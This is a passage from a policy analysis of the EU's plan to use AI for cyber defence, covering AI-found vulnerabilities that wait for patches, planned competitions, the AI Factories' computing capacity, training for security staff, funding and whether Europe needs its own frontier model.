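Newer models do not seem to have narrowed the gap. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, yet the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes between VulnCheck's September and November counts. The figures end a week before Mythos 5.2 came out, so its effect is unknown. The models can probably write more of the missing patches than these figures reflect, but that does not help while the patches go unchecked.

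The Commission is therefore right that repair lags behind discovery, but the main cause is probably a shortage of people to check and accept fixes, more than AI being bad at writing them. FuzzingBrain's results fit this explanation. It reported about two flaws per project, compared with more than seven for Anthropic, and maintainers had patched 58% of the flaws it found, compared with 12% for Glasswing. The comparison is rough because the projects and periods differ.

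If this is correct, it would be better for the Grand Challenge to score teams on how many patches maintainers accept and how little time each one takes to review. A prize for the most patches would reward teams for sending maintainers even more to read. ENISA made a similar recommendation in July, to move resources from finding flaws to ranking and repairing them. For the same reason, an experienced engineer is likely to help a project in the open-source campaign more than another scanning tool would.

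### Where both actions stand

By early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, neither action was known to have launched. No sponsors, list of critical components or catalogue of services were known for the campaign, and no budget, prize money or rules for the Grand Challenge.

The Grand Challenge is separate from an earlier call by the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026), which offered €20 million in grants for research projects on tools to make software and hardware more secure. That call opened in March, four months before the plan, and closed on 15 September.

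Germany has moved faster with its own competition. The research ministry published the rules on 27 November, according to *KI-Cybersecurity-Competition* (Handschuh, 2026). Teams must use open models to build systems that find flaws, judge whether attackers could exploit them, and write patches. The competition is closer than the Commission's plan to what the Dutch researchers asked for, because judging exploitability means thinking like an attacker. Teams that discover real flaws must report them immediately and confidentially to the manufacturer and a German response team.

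| | US AI Cyber Challenge | German competition | EU Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and patch flaws | Find flaws, assess them and write patches | Assist with the whole of remediation |
| Money | $30.5 million in prizes | Up to €2.5 million per team | None announced |
| Timing | 2023 to 2025 | Apply by 18 January 2027; start on 1 April 2027 | Launch due by 31 December 2026 |
| Results | Open source | Public, for use only in the European Economic Area and Switzerland | To be available to organisations across Europe |

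The German competition will probably attract many of the teams the Commission wants. Handschuh notes that each person may take part in only one application, and the best teams will be busy for two years. The Commission could benefit from this by letting the German finalists enter their systems in the European challenge and focusing its own money on what the German rules leave out, such as getting patches accepted and installed.

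The American and German timetables both last about two years. If the Commission opens the Grand Challenge in December and follows a similar schedule, a finished system would be ready around the end of 2028. By then, Anthropic alone would have reported more than 16,000 further flaws to open-source projects if it kept up its pace from the summer and autumn of 2026. The sponsors could start much sooner, since a company can lend an engineer as soon as ENISA has a list of projects that want one.

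## European computing power, investment and skills

An AI system that repairs software flaws needs computing power and people who can check its work. Under Key Action 8, the Commission wants to open AI Factories to organisations that use AI for cyber defence, and under Key Action 9 it wants security staff to learn to work with AI. The Commission gives no budget for either action. In the same part of the plan, it also aims for European frontier models, for which it expects Europe to need hundreds of billions of euros.

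### Computing time at the AI Factories

Europe has 19 AI Factories in 16 EU countries, according to *AI Factories* by EuroHPC JU, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries run shared supercomputers. Another 13 sites, called antennas, offer access from other countries, including a few outside the EU such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The totals have not changed since PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reported them in April. Key Action 8 concerns who can use the Factories and for what, and does not promise more of them.

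In November, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) placed JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful. Alice Recoque, Europe's second machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second, should follow in 2027. The ranking overstates Europe's strength in AI because AI companies rarely submit their own data centres to it.

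Startups and small and medium-sized companies can use the Factories free of charge and get technical help. They can start with the entry-level scheme described in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, which is first come, first served and gives access within two working days. A cybersecurity startup that wants to try an open model can apply now, without waiting for Key Action 8.

The action would make more difference to larger, established organisations, such as a national cybersecurity agency or an electricity grid operator. The Commission does not specify in the plan whether they would have to pay, how much computing time they could get, or whether urgent security work would take priority over other uses. Without priority, they might get access too late for it to be of much use during a wave of attacks.

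Key Action 8 covers testing, training and deploying models, which make very different demands on a supercomputer. A startup might need a few hours to test how many known flaws an open model finds in a set of programs. Training takes longer and also requires good data. The European Commission wants AI Factories that focus on cybersecurity to offer suitable datasets, ranging from public data to sensitive industrial and security records. A model trained on thousands of real intrusions would probably be better at detecting new ones, but companies may hesitate to share records that show how someone broke into their systems.

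Deployment is the hardest of these to provide. Supercomputers normally run jobs of limited length, and users wait their turn. A tool that sorts a hospital's security alerts has to run continuously, even when the supercomputer is down for maintenance. The hospital would probably do better to choose and adapt a model at an AI Factory, then run it on its own servers or in a commercial European data centre.

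Key Action 8 would not let anyone run Mythos 5.2 on a European supercomputer either, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers, set during training, that a computer needs to run the model. Unless an American company agrees to install a closed model in Europe, "sovereign compute" will in practice run only open-weight or European models.

The Commission also wants to use future AI Gigafactories, which would be much larger. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reported on 30 July that the EU had opened a call for up to seven of them. The Commission estimates that each will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's opinion article *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The article adds that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial,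 market-driven model". Operators will therefore need paying customers, and security teams may have to compete with them for computing time.

The Gigafactories are also some way off. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in November, in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, that the project was not yet fully under way because member states disagreed about competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. For the next year or two, cyber defenders can realistically count only on the existing Factories.

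### Training for security staff

The European Commission thinks AI may worsen the existing shortage of cybersecurity skills. AI can take over some routine work, but a team that relies on it needs people who understand both computer security and the ways a model can go wrong.

Under Key Action 9, the Commission, member states and industry are to develop training modules for people who already work in cybersecurity. The modules fall under the EU Cybersecurity Skills Academy, which is mainly a framework in which companies, training providers and universities pledge to offer training. This lets the Commission build on existing partnerships, but the number and quality of courses will depend heavily on what those partners are willing to provide.

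The Commission describes the training content only broadly, as the safe use of advanced models and the management of risks specific to AI. A useful module for people who watch networks for intrusions might include an exercise where trainees have to find the two mistakes in an AI tool's summaries of 50 alerts. Another exercise could teach them to recognise prompt injection. Such exercises would stay useful for longer than lessons on a particular product, since AI companies now replace their best models every few months.

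ENISA is responsible for updating the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which describes the tasks and skills of typical jobs such as incident responder and penetration tester. Employers can use these descriptions to write job advertisements, and training providers can use them to plan courses. In the updated version, a penetration tester might need to know how to attack an AI assistant as well as a website.

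It would make sense to update the profiles before writing the courses, so that the courses teach what employers want. But the Commission has given a date only for the courses, the fourth quarter of 2026. ENISA and the training providers could still work in parallel and use early courses to work out which skills the profiles should include.

The Cybersecurity Skills Academy already existed when the Commission adopted the plan. The Commission wants to look for ways to combine the academy's work with that of a separate AI Skills Academy, which will offer specialised programmes in generative AI and advanced computing. PubAffairs Bruxelles described the AI academy in April as work in progress, and the Commission still called it "upcoming" in July.

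### Money committed and money proposed

The plan's main research funding is €200 million for AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI itself. The money comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a programme that helps organisations adopt digital technology, and covers the period until the current EU budget ends in 2027. Part of it will pay for the three Horizon Europe projects due to start at the end of 2026, which will work on tools that detect attacks, respond to them and repair systems automatically.

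The ECCC has an open call for funding under Digital Europe, worth up to €96 million. According to CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call*, €15 million is for AI tools for public authorities, cybersecurity teams and organisations covered by NIS2, and €20 million is for AI tools for small and medium-sized companies. Together, these amounts specifically for AI tools make up a little over a third of the call. Another €15 million is for preparedness in highly critical sectors, which can include test attacks, exercises and training. The rest is for work such as helping organisations comply with EU laws and protecting undersea cables.

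The following table separates committed funding from proposals.

| Status | Amount | Where it comes from | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | €200 million | Horizon Europe and Digital Europe | AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI | By the end of 2027 |
| Committed | €100 million | European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund | Strategic defence technology companies, including some in cybersecurity and AI | Investments in cyber and AI companies possible by the end of 2026 |
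| Committed, open to applicants | €96 million | Digital Europe, through the ECCC | Cybersecurity, including €15 million for AI tools for authorities and critical organisations | Applications until 14 January 2027 |
| Proposed | About €30 billion | Public and private money | Up to seven AI Gigafactories | Call opened in July 2026 |
| Proposed | €50 billion | Public money, intended to attract private investors | Large stakes in companies in critical technologies | Depends on the next EU budget |

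Adding the committed amounts together would not give a reliable total for cybersecurity and AI. The ECCC's call is part of Digital Europe, so the €200 million may already include some of it. The EIC Fund's €100 million is for defence technology in general, and the Commission has not said how much of it will go to cybersecurity or AI.

The EIC money is separate from another €100 million that the Commission announced in November, which is not part of the plan. The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) reported that this sum would go to the European Investment Bank (EIB) Group's Defence Equity Facility, which invests in defence, space and cybersecurity companies.

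The €50 billion comes from an idea that was still at an early stage in July, when the Commission was consulting member states and the EIB Group about a new body to buy stakes in technology companies. On 25 November it presented the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which appears to be the same idea. *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to keep the companies based in Europe. *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also wants to rely less on American and Chinese technology.

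The fund would fill a gap in EU investment. HedgeCo Insights' *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026) explains that the EIC can invest up to €30 million in a company at a time and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million. A company building a frontier model may need billions. Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point", but the amount depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which leaders were still negotiating in late November. Even if they agree to the full sum, it will have to cover quantum computing as well as frontier AI, and possibly clean energy, biotechnology and defence.

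### Hundreds of billions

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion, about $551 billion, for its broader goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). She gave the figure after EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November. trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an Austrian news report, describes the same sum as money for AI, including computing power and European frontier models. Xinhua's broader description is probably more accurate, because it matches how the Commission later presented the figure alongside the equity fund.

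Four American companies expect to spend more than that in 2026 alone. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned capital spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, about a third more than von der Leyen's estimate. Meta's figure has risen since July, when The Record put it at around $125 billion.

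These totals are higher than the real cost of a frontier model, because the American companies are also building data centres for millions of cloud customers and expect to earn the money back. The Commission has not explained how much of its "hundreds of billions" would go to training models and how much to the data centres needed to run them for European businesses. Without that breakdown, it is impossible to say whether Europe could afford one competitive model for security and defence, even if it cannot match American spending overall.

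Most of the money would have to come from private investors. If the €50 billion fund were the only public contribution towards the €500 billion, each public euro would have to attract nine private ones. That is a lot to expect, especially as investors could back American AI companies with far more customers. HedgeCo Insights warns that, if poorly governed, the fund could instead distort prices or push private funds out of deals they would have made anyway.

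### Steps towards a European frontier model

The most concrete project is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. In June, it won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which is separate from the planned competition on repairing software flaws. According to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*, the consortium will build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission required the model to have more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The consortium will train it on EuroHPC supercomputers and had not announced a release date as of June.

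The requirements reported in June concern size, openness and human languages, and none of them guarantees that EUROPA will be good at cybersecurity. A large model can still be bad at programming, and knowing more human languages does not help it find security flaws in devices. The consortium would need to train and test the model specifically for security work, and an AI Factory with good cybersecurity data could help with this.

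EUROPA might count as a frontier model even if it trails the best American ones. The plan uses the definition of frontier AI in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which covers models and systems that "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art. A model six months behind could plausibly meet that definition. It could be very useful to European defenders, but they would learn little from the label about how well it compares with Mythos.

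In July, the European Commission was also working with France and Germany to set up a European Frontier AI Initiative to back promising research, attract talent and help researchers start companies. The Commission gave no budget or launch date. It also funds a network of research laboratories working on frontier AI. These efforts could produce the people and ideas for a later European model, but they are a long way from a system that a security team could use.

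The Cloud and AI Development Act could help with computing power. Under the Commission's proposal, frontier projects would count as priority projects and receive some of the EU's computing resources, in addition to what member states provide. The Act would also expand European data centres. In July it was still a proposal, which Parliament and the Council must approve before it takes effect. Laws of this kind often take more than a year to pass, so the Act is unlikely to help much before 2028.

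In Dublin, the leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, addressed them. The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation. António Costa, chair of the European Council, said the next EU budget, and especially its proposed Competitiveness Fund, would be decisive.

French President Emmanuel Macron said European technology companies should get their first large contracts in Europe, according to trend. Governments already buy cybersecurity services, so this would not need to wait for the new budget. An early contract can also help a young company attract investors. The risk is that a hospital or ministry ends up with a weaker product because it is European, so buyers would still need to test products.

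The discussion produced no reported agreement on how to share the cost of a European model. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting, on 26 and 27 November, and the equity fund followed on 25 November. The leaders plan to return to AI in February 2027.

### Building models or adopting open ones

The main question for cybersecurity is whether Europe can be reasonably secure without its own frontier models if it runs open-weight models from elsewhere on European computers.

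Open models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. At the pace of progress AISI estimated in February, the best closed models would be able to handle hacking tasks roughly two and a half times as long as those the best open models can handle. That difference matters a lot when searching for unknown flaws in difficult code, but much less when sorting alerts or checking whether a patch is missing.

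Six to seven months before Epoch AI's publication on 16 October was mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best open models may therefore be close to that model's level, but the estimate is too rough to show that they have reached it.

Running such a model is also far cheaper than building one. Models are often compressed to one byte per parameter. At that size, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 400 gigabytes of memory, which a single server with eight high-end AI chips can provide. A national agency or large hospital group could afford such a server or share one, while a small water company would need to use someone else's. American companies design most of these chips, so the hardware is not fully independent either. But an American export ban could end access to Mythos the same day, while chips already installed in Europe would keep working.

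For everyday defence, the comparison with attackers' tools matters more. Some attackers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in the autumn relied on cheap open models, and a European organisation with a good open model has tools of similar quality. It would be at a greater disadvantage against a hostile state with its own frontier model, so the Commission's argument for European models is strongest in defence and other sensitive areas.

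Another disadvantage of open models is that attackers can download them on the same day as defenders, so organisations that rely only on open models get no head start like the one Project Glasswing gave its members. Even that head start is short if open models follow after six or seven months, given how slowly open-source projects have been able to patch the flaws Anthropic reports.

The supply of open models is also uncertain, because the strongest are Chinese and their makers could decide to keep the next versions closed. Europeans could keep using the copies they had downloaded, but at the pace of progress AISI reports, those would be badly outdated within a year. EUROPA could be valuable as insurance against this even if it never leads the field, provided the consortium keeps updating it.

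Hospitals and power companies therefore don't need a European frontier model for most of the defensive work they should be doing now. Open models and enough computing power would cover a good deal of it, and waiting for a European equivalent of Mythos would leave these organisations less protected in the meantime. The reasons to build a European model are longer-term needs and defence against the most capable opponents. Computing power and trained staff are useful for both current and longer-term defence, so it seems sensible to fund them first.

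EUROPA would not automatically give European defenders a head start either, because the consortium plans to release the model as open source and attackers could use it too. The consortium could give ENISA and the maintainers of critical software the finished model a few months before publishing it. That would cost very little compared with building the model and would not need any foreign government's approval.
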